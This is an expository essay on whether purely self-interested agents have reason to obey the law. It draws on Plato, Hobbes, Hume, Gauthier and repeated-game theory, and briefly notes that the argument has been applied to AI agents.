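# Self-interested reasons to obey the law

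## The claim and the concepts it needs

Self-interested reasons to obey the law are reasons that apply even to someone who does not care about other people or about the law as such. Suppose a grain merchant takes 100 in advance for a cargo that will cost her 70 to buy and ship. She keeps 30 if she delivers and the whole 100 if she does not. She does not care about the buyer, and she can claim that the ship sank. The problem is whether she has any reason to send the grain.

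The claim is that the merchant can have a self-interested reason to obey the law, and that this reason can be strong enough to decide her choice. A breach is the breaking of a law, or of a contract that the other party has kept. The gain from breach, g, is how much more one breach yields immediately than compliance would have, which for the merchant is 70. She must weigh this gain against four possible losses. A court may impose a legal penalty, such as a fine or damages. Customers and suppliers who hear of the breach may refuse to deal with her again, or do so only on worse terms. Allies who would have lent her money or defended her may abandon her. Enforcers who now regard her as a lawbreaker may watch her more closely, making even her lawful business more expensive.

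The idea is old. Adam Smith attributed dealers' honesty to self-interest in a passage from his *Lectures on Jurisprudence* (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). He argued that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts in a day cannot gain as much by cheating his neighbours as "the very appearance of a cheat would make him lose". Smith was contrasting people who expect many future dealings with people who seldom deal with one another, and much of the difficulty with the claim arises from that contrast.

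Here, "self-interested" describes any agent that gives no weight to others' welfare or to the law, whatever its goal. The merchant may want money for herself or statues of her horse all over the country, and she needs customers in either case. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a goal the agent already has, and the four losses above provide reasons of this kind. The agent need not be human, and one that no court can fine may still have trading partners it could lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the argument from trade to AI systems. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that an AI agent's conduct will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status and prospects of liability.

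### Three questions about obedience

Whether obeying the law serves a person's interests is a separate question from whether there is a moral duty to obey and from why people in fact obey. The three are easy to confuse because they can all be asked about the same act, such as delivering the grain.

Philosophers have mostly written about the moral duty to obey the law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* sets aside the "obvious" self-interested reasons, such as avoiding punishment and loss of reputation, in its second sentence, and spends the rest on whether the mere fact that the law requires something makes it wrong to do otherwise. Some theorists base such a duty on a transaction with the state or with fellow citizens, because people have consented, owe gratitude, or would be acting unfairly if they benefited from others' restraint without showing any. Others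 base it on a duty that everyone has to support just institutions, or simply on membership of a political community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), none of these answers is now widely accepted.

The self-interested argument does not depend on any of them. *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* lists as one form of philosophical anarchism the view that apparent reasons to obey are merely prudential reasons to avoid a fine or other punishment. The paper rejects this view and argues that there are moral reasons to obey, but someone who holds the view can still accept everything the merchant's case is meant to establish. Nor does a self-interested reason to comply establish a duty to comply. A mugger's victim usually does well to hand over the wallet, but nobody infers from this that the victim has a duty to do so.

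John Austin, the nineteenth-century English jurist, held that to have a legal duty is to be liable to suffer some evil for disobeying a command. This would collapse the distinction between duty and self-interest, because someone who asked about her duties would be asking about her risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) reports that the theory did not survive the criticisms of H.L.A. Hart, a later legal philosopher. The highest courts have a duty to apply the law although nobody stands ready to punish them. The law also does not treat murdering and going to prison as equivalent to not murdering. A purely self-interested agent, however, is indifferent between obeying the law and breaking it whenever both leave it equally well off, so it treats a fine as a price. This limits what an argument from self-interest can establish, and evidence about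 the size of fines cannot remove that limit.

The same entry distinguishes complying with the law from obeying it. To obey, in the strict sense, is to do what the law requires because the law requires it. A self-interested agent can comply with the law but never obeys it in this sense. Below, "obey" means "comply" unless the context makes clear that the motive matters.

Why people obey the law is an empirical question, to be studied with surveys and experiments. People may obey out of fear of punishment, habit, or a belief that the authorities are fair. Someone who pays her taxes out of habit may be doing just what she would do if she calculated her own interest. A high rate of compliance is therefore only weak evidence that obeying is in people's interest. Even if most people obey for moral reasons, obeying may still be in their interest.

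The claim could be that obeying the law usually pays or that it always pays. A single counterexample refutes the stronger version, and the merchant is one if this is her last voyage before she retires abroad under another name. In such cases, instrumental reasons to obey can be outweighed by whatever else the agent wants. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought that a binding obligation works differently, by excluding some contrary reasons, such as convenience, from consideration altogether. A self-interested agent still weighs those reasons. The defensible claim is therefore that obeying the law usually pays under certain conditions, which need to be identified.

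The other distinction is between the wording of a law and its purpose. Suppose the contract says only "grain", and the merchant ships grain too mouldy to sell. If no implied term on quality applies, she has found a loophole, an act that the wording of a rule permits but its purpose forbids. Her legal risk is small, but the buyer may not order again next year. Reasons to follow a rule's wording need not be reasons to respect its purpose.

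### One exchange, played once

The standard model of the merchant's temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised around 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners, but a story about two traders fits better here. Each has promised to send the other a crate of goods, both crates travel at the same time, and each trader must decide whether to fill the crate or send it empty. The numbers below come from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, and the first in each cell is trader A's payoff.

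| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends a full crate, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by breaching. If B sends an empty crate, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaching. A does not know what B will do, but does better by sending an empty crate either way. The same is true for B. Both therefore send empty crates and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

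The traders could reach this result even if they were neither greedy nor ignorant of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, and that the payoffs may stand for any goals. Two charities with different causes could therefore reach the same result. If the players meet only once, the exact payoffs do not matter, provided that each player prefers exploiting the other to mutual compliance, mutual compliance to mutual breach, and mutual breach to being exploited.

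The merchant's case differs in that her buyer has already moved. The economic historian Avner Greif considers this normal in trade, since some time nearly always passes between one side's performance and the other's. *The fundamental problem of exchange* (Greif 2000) models it as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, in which only the party who moves second can cheat. Suppose the buyer pays 100 for grain that is worth 120 to him. If the merchant delivers, he gains 20 and she gains 30. If she does not, he loses 100 and she gains 100. Without penalties or later dealings, she will keep the money and not deliver. The buyer can foresee this, so he does not pay, and neither of them gains anything. David Hume described the same problem with two farmers who could have helped each other at harvest.

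The merchant's freedom to cheat thus costs her 30. Before the buyer pays, she would be better off if a court could punish her for keeping the money, because then he would trust her with it. This gives even a wholly selfish agent a reason to want the law to bind it. But once the agent has the money, its reason to deliver has to come from an actual penalty or an actual loss of future business. Some defences of the self-interested argument wrongly treat a reason to want to be bound as a reason to deliver.

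### Equilibrium, discounting and reputation

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the table, mutual breach is an equilibrium because a trader who alone switches to a full crate drops from 1 to 0. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because a trader who alone switches to breach goes up from 3 to 5. Calling an outcome an equilibrium doesn't mean that it is good or that it will happen. Flood and Dresher seem to have become interested in their game because they doubted that its equilibrium was its natural solution.

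Penalties work by changing which outcomes are equilibria. If a court imposes damages of 3 on a trader who breaches against someone who has kept the bargain, cheating a complier now yields 2, less than the 3 from complying, so mutual compliance becomes an equilibrium. Mutual breach remains one as well, because a trader who complies alone still gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together. So even with a penalty large enough to deter, each agent may have a reason to obey only if it expects others to obey.

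An agent's reasons to obey depend on how much reason other agents have to punish disobedience, so the court's behavior also needs explaining. Greif insists that an account of why people keep contracts must include the motives of the judges and police and explain why they do not shirk.

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 30 next season counts as 27 today, and the same loss two seasons away counts as 24.3. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there will be no next season. In his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, John Nash treated a fixed chance that play ends as equivalent to a fixed rate of interest.

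Suppose the probability of discovery, q, is 0.5. If someone finds out that the ship never sailed, a court will make the merchant repay the 100, which is the legal penalty, F. Her expected loss in court is 50, less than the 70 she gains, so the legal penalty alone does not deter her. But discovery would also cost her the value of continued dealings, v, which is the 30 she earns each season from customers who trust her. This adds an expected loss of 15 a season before discounting. At δ = 0.9, the next two seasons add 13.5 and 12.15, which brings her total expected loss above 75, so she ships the grain. At δ = 0.5, all the lost seasons together can never add more than 15, so her total stays below 70 and she keeps the money. Her morals are the same in both cases. A full account of repetition uses these same quantities but needs more apparatus.

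The prospect of losing business can deter her only through her reputation, which is what others believe, from her record, about how she will act. The reputational penalty is the loss, apart from legal penalties, that a discovered wrongdoer suffers because others change how they deal with the wrongdoer. Community enforcement is punishment by people other than the victim, usually by refusing to deal with the offender. All of this assumes that news of the breach travels, that people believe it, and that they prefer to take their business elsewhere. In *History Lessons*, Greif (2006) describes impersonal exchange, in which a merchant decides to deal without expecting to meet the partner again, without knowing the partner's past conduct, and without being able to report misconduct to the partner's future customers. Reputation cannot deter misconduct in such trade, so deterrence has to come from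 some other institution.

### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

A model can show that compliance is possible among selfish agents, and under what assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold anywhere. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* reports an example of this limit. The researchers built software agents, tuned them to replicate human subjects in a small economy with protected property, and used them to predict what people would do once theft cost nothing. The predictions failed because the human subjects created their own property convention.

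Experiments isolate causes better than market data do. An experimenter can let one group of players see each other's records, hide the records from another group, and attribute the difference in cheating to reputation. But laboratory stakes are usually small, and the players know that someone is watching. Market data come from firms with large sums at risk and can be used to measure the reputational penalty in money. But they cover only wrongdoers who were caught, so they provide little information about q, which a firm deciding whether to break the law needs to know as much as the size of the loss.

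Case histories supply context that the other methods leave out, such as who passed on the news of a breach and why anyone punished it. They are also easy to misread. Greif points out that a court with few recorded cases may still have done much to keep merchants honest, because if every merchant expects the court to act, every merchant delivers and there are no cases to record. He compares contract enforcement to a peacetime army, which people judge best by how little they have to use it.

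## Philosophical arguments from Plato to Gauthier

Philosophers who ask whether keeping agreements is in a person's interest have mostly argued about breaches that nobody discovers. For the grain merchant, this is the case in which q, the probability of discovery, is close to zero, so she has little to fear from the court or her customers. A defender of the self-interested argument has to show either that such cases are rarer than they look or that the merchant has a reason to deliver the grain that does not depend on discovery.

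### Glaucon's bargain and the ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, a young Athenian called Glaucon describes what he takes to be the common view of justice, which he does not hold and wants Socrates to refute. On this view, it is naturally good to wrong others and bad to suffer wrong, and the bad outweighs the good. People who have experienced both, and cannot do wrong without also suffering it, agree to give up both and call the terms of their agreement law. Justice is a compromise between the best outcome, doing wrong and going unpunished, and the worst, suffering wrong without being able to retaliate. The two traders with their crates rank their outcomes similarly. Glaucon adds that anyone strong enough to refuse the bargain would be mad to accept it.

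Glaucon tells a story about Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, to show that people keep the bargain only because they must. Gyges takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that he becomes invisible when he turns it inward. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and claims that both would behave the same way.

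This last claim is about psychology, and Glaucon's only evidence for it is his listeners' sense of what they would do. He also claims that the wearer of the ring would be right to steal, which does not depend on how many people would actually steal. If the only reasons to be just are the rewards of seeming just and the penalties for getting caught, the ring removes them all. In the merchant's calculation, the legal penalty and the lost trade no longer count when q is zero, and the gain of 70 remains.

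Glaucon also asks who is happier, an unjust man with a perfect reputation for justice or a just man with a reputation for the worst injustice. He says the unjust man will hold office, marry into any family he likes and trade on good terms, while the just man will die under torture. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus points out that parents who tell their sons to be just usually mention these same offices and marriages. The parents are therefore recommending a reputation for justice, and a clever son will notice that he can have it without being just. Adeimantus concedes that wickedness is often hard to conceal, but says that nothing great is easy and that secret clubs and teachers of rhetoric can help.

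In the rest of the dialogue, Socrates answers that injustice disorders the unjust person's soul, whether or not anyone finds out. If he is right, the wearer of the ring harms himself by acting unjustly. But this gives a reason only to agents whose souls are as Plato describes and who mind the disorder, and a merchant who wants statues of her horse may not mind it. Without Plato's psychology, the argument from reputation is only as strong as q. No real agent has the ring, and Adeimantus's clubs and rhetoricians cost money and sometimes fail, so how often a real agent comes close to Gyges' position remains an open question.

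### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in the aftermath of the English Civil War and wanted to prove that keeping agreements is in everyone's interest, above all the agreement to obey a sovereign. He defines injustice as the failure to perform a covenant, which is an agreement that at least one side performs later. Hobbes then introduces an opponent, the Foole, who grants that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. But the Foole argues that each man's survival and contentment are his own affair, so it is reasonable for him to keep or break a covenant depending on which benefits him more. The Foole's most ambitious example is a breach so beneficial that it puts the breaker beyond the reach of other people's blame and power, such as the seizure of a kingdom.

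Hobbes cannot reply that justice matters more than advantage, because he too thinks that reason serves a person's own preservation. He first narrows the question to cases where the other party has already performed or a common power will compel them to. If two people have only exchanged promises and no power can compel them to perform, there is no valid covenant to break, since whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". A buyer who has paid the merchant has already performed, and so has a captor who has released a prisoner of war on a promise of ransom. Hobbes holds that the prisoner must pay.

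Hobbes replies that if an agent can foresee that an action will probably destroy him, it is a bad choice even if some accident turns it to his benefit. Where there is no common power, everyone is everyone else's enemy, and nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies. Each ally expects the same protection from the alliance as the others. Someone who breaks his covenant declares, in effect, that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. No alliance that understood this would admit him or keep him, so he can belong to one only "by the error of them that receive him". He cannot reasonably count on such errors to keep him alive, and he perishes if he is expelled. So even if he is lucky enough to stay, he has acted against his own preservation.

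Hobbes applies the same reasoning to seizing a kingdom. He thinks that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that if the rebel does succeed, he teaches others to take the throne from him in the same way.

Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, presents Hobbes's reply to the Foole as a change in the payoffs. In a single exchange, the second mover gains most by breaking an agreement that the first mover has kept. Once he also considers that he would be expelled from every future alliance, keeping the agreement becomes his best choice, and the first mover, who can see this, is willing to go first. A sovereign who punishes breaches has the same effect inside a state. Zenzinger notices the awkward consequence that people able to reason this far may not need a sovereign.

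Hobbes thought people needed a sovereign to make them keep their covenants. In his view, words alone are too weak to bind them, and pride in keeping one's word is too rare to rely on, which leaves fear. The sovereign must therefore threaten a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking a covenant. Here Hobbes compares the size of the punishment with the gain but leaves out the chance of being punished. A punishment twice as large as the gain does not deter someone who expects to escape it three times out of four.

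### Breaches that seem safe

Many readers have objected that some breaches are safe. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher otherwise sympathetic to Hobbes, argued in terms of expected value that a breach is rational if discovery is unlikely enough and the gain is large enough. In the merchant's case, at a discount factor of 0.9, discovery costs her 100 in court and 270 in future trade, so keeping the money pays whenever q, the probability of discovery, is below 70/370, or about 19 percent. In Hobbes's state of war the loss is one's life, which makes the threshold much lower but still above zero. The exception is if death counts as infinitely bad, in which case no gain would justify any risk of it.

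One way to defend Hobbes is to narrow his claim. Kinch Hoekstra takes him to show only that it is irrational to declare that one will break covenants when doing so benefits one, or to break them so blatantly that the act amounts to a declaration. Hobbes's reply is then sound, but it would trouble few Fooles. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes’s Claim Against the “Fool”*, argues that the opponent worth answering is covert and has a long future. He gives up on refuting a Foole whose future is short. To Robson, a man with three months to live does not seem foolish if he cheats on a contract undetected and spends the money on something that matters to him. The merchant on her last voyage is in much the same position.

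Some defenders argue that a covert Foole with a long future will eventually be found out. In *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, Corsa (2011) reads Hobbes as warning that someone who breaks covenants for gain risks acquiring the vice of injustice, which his peers will eventually recognize and punish with terrible treatment. Robson adds that the early breaches cause painful guilt, and that if the Foole stops feeling guilty, he will cheat more often and so become easier to catch. A 2 percent risk of being caught per breach does grow to about 64 percent over fifty independent breaches. But this objection is weaker than it sounds, because if each breach is worth its own risk, so is the series. The argument from guilt also applies only to people who feel it.

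Kavka's answer is to stop assessing breaches one by one. On this reading, as Darwall explains it in *History of Modern Ethics*, it may be unwise to trust one's own judgment about which breaches are safe when the stakes are very high and the evidence is poor. It is better to adopt a rule of keeping covenants except when doing so threatens one's life. Darwall compares case-by-case calculation to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has very many chambers. Other people may also be able to tell how someone deliberates. If so, the only dependable way to get a reputation for keeping covenants may be to stop calculating and keep them.

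The first of these reasons depends on the agent's bad judgment. The strict rule may well serve someone who overrates his own cunning better, but an agent who can estimate q accurately would do better with a rule that makes an exception for breaches that really are safe.

Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, reads the reply as an unfinished argument that it is sometimes prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later. Before the buyer pays, the merchant has this kind of reason to want to be bound, but it does her no good after the payment unless she has actually bound herself. Darwall leaves a version of this problem unsolved, in which a person believes it is best for him to be someone who inflexibly keeps covenants but is also convinced that he would do best to break this one.

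Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, thinks Hobbes knew that his reply failed. The reply works only when others can identify whoever broke the covenant, and Hobbes never asks what happens when they cannot. In the 1668 Latin edition of *Leviathan*, he shortened the reply and cut the words about the breaker declaring his principles, which had drawn attention to this weakness. Kiesselbach also cites a passage just after the reply in which Hobbes describes the unjust man as moved by "the apparent benefit of what he is to do", as though a just man had some other motive. This evidence is suggestive at best, because authors cut sentences for many reasons, and Hoekstra treats the same cut as a small adjustment.

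*Reason and Justice* (2023) traces the vagueness of the reply to a tension in Hobbes between the "rational" and the "reasonable". These are John Rawls's terms. Roughly, a rational person pursues their own ends well, and a reasonable person is willing to live with others on fair terms. A purely self-interested agent is at most rational, so an answer that also requires the agent to be reasonable will not persuade it.

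### Hume's farmers, Smith's merchants and the sensible knave

In David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the penalty for breaking a promise is the loss of other people's trust. Hume imagines two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and a neighbor whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by reaping the two fields together, but neither cares about the other. The neighbor expects that if he helps today, he will have to reap alone tomorrow, so he stays at home. The first farmer then has no reason to help him, and both lose their harvests for lack of trust. Hume thought that selfish people could solve this problem without becoming kinder. They learn that others return a service when they hope for further services. They also invent the promise, by which the speaker accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails to keep his word. A promise is therefore worth something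 to the listener only if the speaker will need to be trusted later.

In the *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, Adam Smith argued that a dealer who makes twenty contracts a day has much to gain from a good reputation. Ambassadors, he said, are less honest and pride themselves on small deceptions, because nations deal with one another only two or three times a century and can gain more from one trick than they lose by a bad name. He explained national differences in honesty the same way, holding that the Dutch kept their word best because they traded most. These are a lecturer's impressions, and ambassadors differ from merchants in other ways, such as having a government at home that praises them for the trick. A dealer also loses business only if he appears to cheat, so one who cheats without appearing to loses nothing, as Glaucon had said.

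Hume returned to this dealer in 1751, in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he asks whether everyone who cares about his own happiness will do best by practicing every moral duty. He thinks the answer is obviously yes for most virtues, since drunkenness harms the drinker and nobody wants others to avoid his company. The only possible exception he allows is justice, which for him is mainly respect for property.

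Pigden sets out the difficulty in *A ‘Sensible Knave’?*. The knave is sensible in the old sense of level-headed. He agrees that society could not survive without respect for property, and that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. But he also sees that one discreet theft will not destroy society, so he follows the rule and, in Hume's phrase, "takes advantage of all the exceptions". Since nobody knows what he has done, he does not set a bad example either.

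Hume's reply from self-interest is that knaves are less clever than they think. A man who meant to cheat only moderately and secretly meets a large temptation that is hard to hide, gives in, and loses his reputation for good. Like Kavka's argument for rules, this is a warning about misjudging q, and a careful knave can heed it and keep cheating.

Hume's other reply is that honest people value peace of mind and a sense of their own integrity above money. Pigden points out that this is close to a tautology, since honest people are more or less defined as those who care more about doing right than about profit. Hume admits that it will be hard to find an argument that satisfies a man whose heart does not rebel at villainy, and Pigden says bluntly that Hume has no such argument.

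This second reply does not rest on self-interest alone. Someone who would be miserable after cheating has a self-interested reason not to cheat, but only because he already cares about honesty. An agent that gives no weight to other people or to the law as such has no such feelings. Hume was not greatly worried, because he thought most people have them. For politics he recommended changing the knave's incentives rather than trying to persuade him. Constitutions should be designed as if every man were a knave, so that each man's private interest leads him to serve the public.

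Pigden uses examples from Jane Austen's novels to argue that Hume conceded too little. Mr Elliot in *Persuasion* is ungrateful, greedy and deceitful without being unjust in Hume's narrow sense, and he profits from it. A knave who treats his equals and superiors decently can often exploit his inferiors without losing the good opinion of anyone he needs. Hume's own remarks on creatures too weak to resist raise a more extreme form of this worry.

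### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on discovery and punishment. Zenzinger reports that in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argues that Hobbes was wrong to let the Foole ask whether each act of keeping a covenant is in a person's interest. Gauthier thinks the better question is which disposition is in a person's interest. He also objects that a sovereign is expensive, and that everyone would do better if they could keep agreements without paying for one. Zenzinger replies on Hobbes's behalf that there may be no cheaper arrangement.

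A straightforward maximizer chooses, on each occasion, the act that best serves its goals. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, provided that the outcome is nearly fair and nearly the best the parties can achieve together. Otherwise it acts as a straightforward maximizer would. Gauthier insists that the two differ even when the straightforward maximizer takes a long view. A merchant who delivers because she wants next season's orders is still a straightforward maximizer, whereas a constrained maximizer also delivers on her last voyage if she has dealt with another constrained maximizer. A constrained maximizer therefore has a reason to obey a law that works as a fair bargain which others keep, but the argument gives it no reason to obey a law that is plainly unfair to it.

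Suppose that each party gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does, and that an agent who exploits a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the victim with 0. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers get 2/3 from each other and 1/3 from straightforward maximizers, who always get 1/3 because nobody cooperates with them. An agent gets more by not cooperating, whatever the other party does, but this is a reason to be a straightforward maximizer only if the other party's conduct does not depend on one's own disposition.

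Real dispositions are harder to read. Gauthier therefore assumes that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge them better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in a population that pairs off at random. Let m be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let e be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one takes it for its own kind while the other sees through it, so that exploitation follows. All other meetings end in non-cooperation and yield 1/3. The expected payoffs are:

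- constrained maximizer: 1/3 + rm/3 − (1 − r)e/3
- straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2re/3

The constrained maximizer gains an extra 1/3 whenever it finds a partner and loses 1/3 whenever it becomes a victim. The straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 whenever it finds a victim. Constraint is therefore the better strategy when rm − (1 − r)e > 2re, which simplifies to m/e > (1 + r)/r, where r is the constrained share of the population, m is the chance of mutual recognition, and e is the chance of being exploited unawares. If half the population is constrained, mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as being exploited unawares. With m at 0.6 and e at 0.1, the constrained maximizer expects about 0.42 and the straightforward one about 0.37. If e rises to 0.3, the constrained maximizer expects about 0.38 and the straightforward one about 0.43.

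The condition is harder to meet when constrained maximizers are scarce. If they make up a tenth of the population, m must be more than eleven times e, and even when nearly everyone is constrained, m must be more than twice e. The argument can explain why constraint might survive in a population where most agents are already constrained, but it does little to explain how the first few constrained agents could benefit from it.

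Adeimantus's advice also still applies, because an agent would do best by seeming constrained without being so. A successful imitator gains 1 from each victim, and every improvement in imitation raises e. Gauthier replies that dispositions are partly visible, so an agent cannot reliably fake constraint, and that constrained maximizers have every reason to get better at spotting fakes. How well this reply works depends on what the parties can observe. Among villagers who have known each other for years, the ratio may easily exceed 3. A buyer who knows the merchant only from a letter has almost no evidence of the merchant's disposition, and philosophical argument cannot supply it.

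Even perfectly visible dispositions would not be enough if agents could change them. Zenzinger describes two players, the second of whom has a constrained disposition when the first commits to cooperating. The second player would still rather exploit than cooperate, so she drops the disposition and takes the larger payoff. The first player foresees this and does not commit. To prevent such changes, Gauthier needs agents to give up the ability to change their dispositions, and Zenzinger finds no explicit argument in his work that doing so is rational. The argument Zenzinger constructs for him relies on the premise that if it is rational to choose a disposition, it is rational to do whatever is needed to put it into effect. An agent may accept that premise and still have no way to make its dispositions permanent. The merchant may sincerely intend to deliver when she takes the buyer's 100, and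 then find, as she is about to retire, that sending the ship would serve nothing she wants.

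## Repeated-game models of keeping and breaking rules

A merchant who cannot bind herself in advance needs a reason to deliver the goods after the buyer has paid. The prospect of losing future business can give her one. Game theorists have worked out how much future business this takes and what the other traders have to know.

### The threshold for compliance

Suppose the two traders who exchange crates now meet every season, with no fixed end. A trader who receives an empty crate may not know whether the sender cheated or thieves emptied it on the way, so let q be the chance that he traces a breach to the sender. Both traders send full crates until one traces a breach, after which both send empty crates forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

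With the payoffs used earlier, a trader gets 3 a season when both comply and 5 when he alone breaches, so the gain from breach, g, is 2. Once cooperation ends, he gets 1 a season instead of 3, so the value of continued dealings, v, is also 2.

A breach gains him g at once. With probability q, it also costs him v in every later season. Next season's loss is worth δv today, the loss after that is worth δ²v, and so on, and these amounts add up to δv/(1 − δ). He does at least as well by complying if

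g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ g/(g + qv).

Since g and v are equal here, the threshold is 1/(1 + q). The last column of the table shows how many further seasons the trader must expect, on average, if he discounts the future only because the trade may end.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Lowest δ at which he complies | Further seasons he must expect |
|---|---|---|
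| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0 | out of reach | no number is enough |

A larger temptation, like a smaller chance of discovery, raises the threshold. If one unusual crate raises g to 20, the threshold is 0.91 even when the other trader traces every breach. A trader may therefore keep his word for years and break it over one exceptional crate. A court that imposed a penalty F on traced breaches would add qF to the expected loss from cheating and so lower the threshold. The threshold is the same whether a trader plans to cheat once or every season until someone catches him.

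The grim trigger threat is credible because mutual breach is an equilibrium of the single exchange. But the punishment hurts the victim as much as the offender. Both would be better off if they resumed cooperating, and an offender who expects this has less reason to fear the punishment.

In his survey of these models, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) gives the same condition for the case in which everyone sees everything (q = 1). He points out that the threshold then does not depend on the number of players. Large groups have trouble cooperating mainly because their members see little of what the others do.

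The formula also assumes that an untraced breach changes nobody's behavior, so the buyer who believes the ship sank will order as before next season. If he becomes warier of all merchants, the one who cheated him also loses some trade, and she may have a reason to comply even when q is zero.

### What the folk theorems prove

The grim trigger is one of infinitely many strategies for a repeated game. The folk theorems are a family of results, going back to a proof by John Nash in 1950, about which outcomes patient players can sustain in equilibrium. In the standard version, everyone observes every move. Subject to a technical condition, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any set of average payoffs that they could jointly produce and that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. A trader in the table can always secure 1 by sending empty crates,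 so an average of 3 each is one of the outcomes that patient traders can sustain.

Much worse arrangements are also equilibria. Universal breach remains one however patient the traders are. Suppose instead that trader B sends a full crate every season while trader A does so only every other season. A averages 4 a season and B averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual breach, neither trader gains by departing from it at δ = 0.9. B has a self-interested reason to tolerate being cheated every other season, because permanent mutual breach would give B only 1 a season.

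In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf reads Hobbes's reply to the Foole as an early folk-theorem argument, in which the Foole's neighbors keep covenants only with people who have kept theirs. Brian Skyrms objected that this shows only that keeping covenants can be prudent, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that it must be. Vanderschraaf agrees, and adds that Hobbes gives no argument for why the neighbors would be this selective. The Foole loses by keeping his covenants if his neighbors mostly break theirs, and he does best by cheating them all if they keep covenants with everyone.

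The Foole may also be unable to tell whether his neighbors would punish a breach or tolerate anything, because both kinds of people behave the same way until someone breaks a rule. If everyone around him complies, he can learn which kind they are only by finding out what happened to past offenders or by risking a breach himself.

### Strangers in a large market

A merchant in a big port may seldom meet the same buyer twice, so she loses little if a buyer she cheats refuses to deal with her again, and the penalty has to come from other people. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) extended the theory to agents who change partners over time. In one of his results, a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels by a systematic rule. A trader needs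 to know only his current partner's label, but the label has to be accurate, and Vanderschraaf notes that Kandori did not consider forged labels.

Kandori also showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation when each agent knows only his own experience. Pei (2023) describes the strategy in *Lecture 16*. An even number of players pair off at random each round. Each player sees only what happens in his own pairings and never learns who his partners were. Everyone starts by complying. After a player breaches or is paired with someone who does, he breaches in every later round.

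A single breach then spreads. In the next round the original breacher and his victim each cheat someone new, which makes four breachers, and the number roughly doubles every round until they start meeting one another. More than half the traders would be breaching after about ten rounds in a group of 1,000, and after about twenty in a group of a million. The original breacher keeps cheating people in the meantime, so he must care more about future payoffs to be deterred than a trader who would lose his only partner at once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and ignoring random variation in who meets whom, δ must be at least about 0.93 among 1,000 traders and about 0.97 among a million to deter the first breach.

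These thresholds are high, but they rise slowly as the population grows. Wolitzky's general explanation is that the infection spreads exponentially at first, so the time it takes to return to the breacher grows only with the logarithm of the population.

It is less clear that victims would retaliate by breaching in turn. Someone who receives an empty crate in the first round knows that at most one other trader has started to breach. If he breaches too, he speeds up the collapse of a market he depends on for his living. He may do better to accept the loss and keep complying, and if the breacher expects victims to do this, the threat of contagion will not deter him. Kandori's proof that victims would retaliate requires that a trader lose a great deal by complying with a breacher, and Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

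Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. After every round, a public random draw decides whether there is an amnesty, after which all the traders go back to complying. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a trader is exactly indifferent about starting a contagion. Once a contagion is under way, one more breach does less harm, because some of the traders it would reach would have stopped complying anyway. A trader who is indifferent about starting a contagion will therefore prefer to pass it on. With this change, compliance is an equilibrium for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs if the traders are patient enough.

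Ellison also showed that traders can do without the public draw by treating rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and likewise for the rest. A breach then affects play only in every tenth round, which weakens the punishment much as an amnesty would. The proof is ingenious, but it is hard to imagine merchants doing this.

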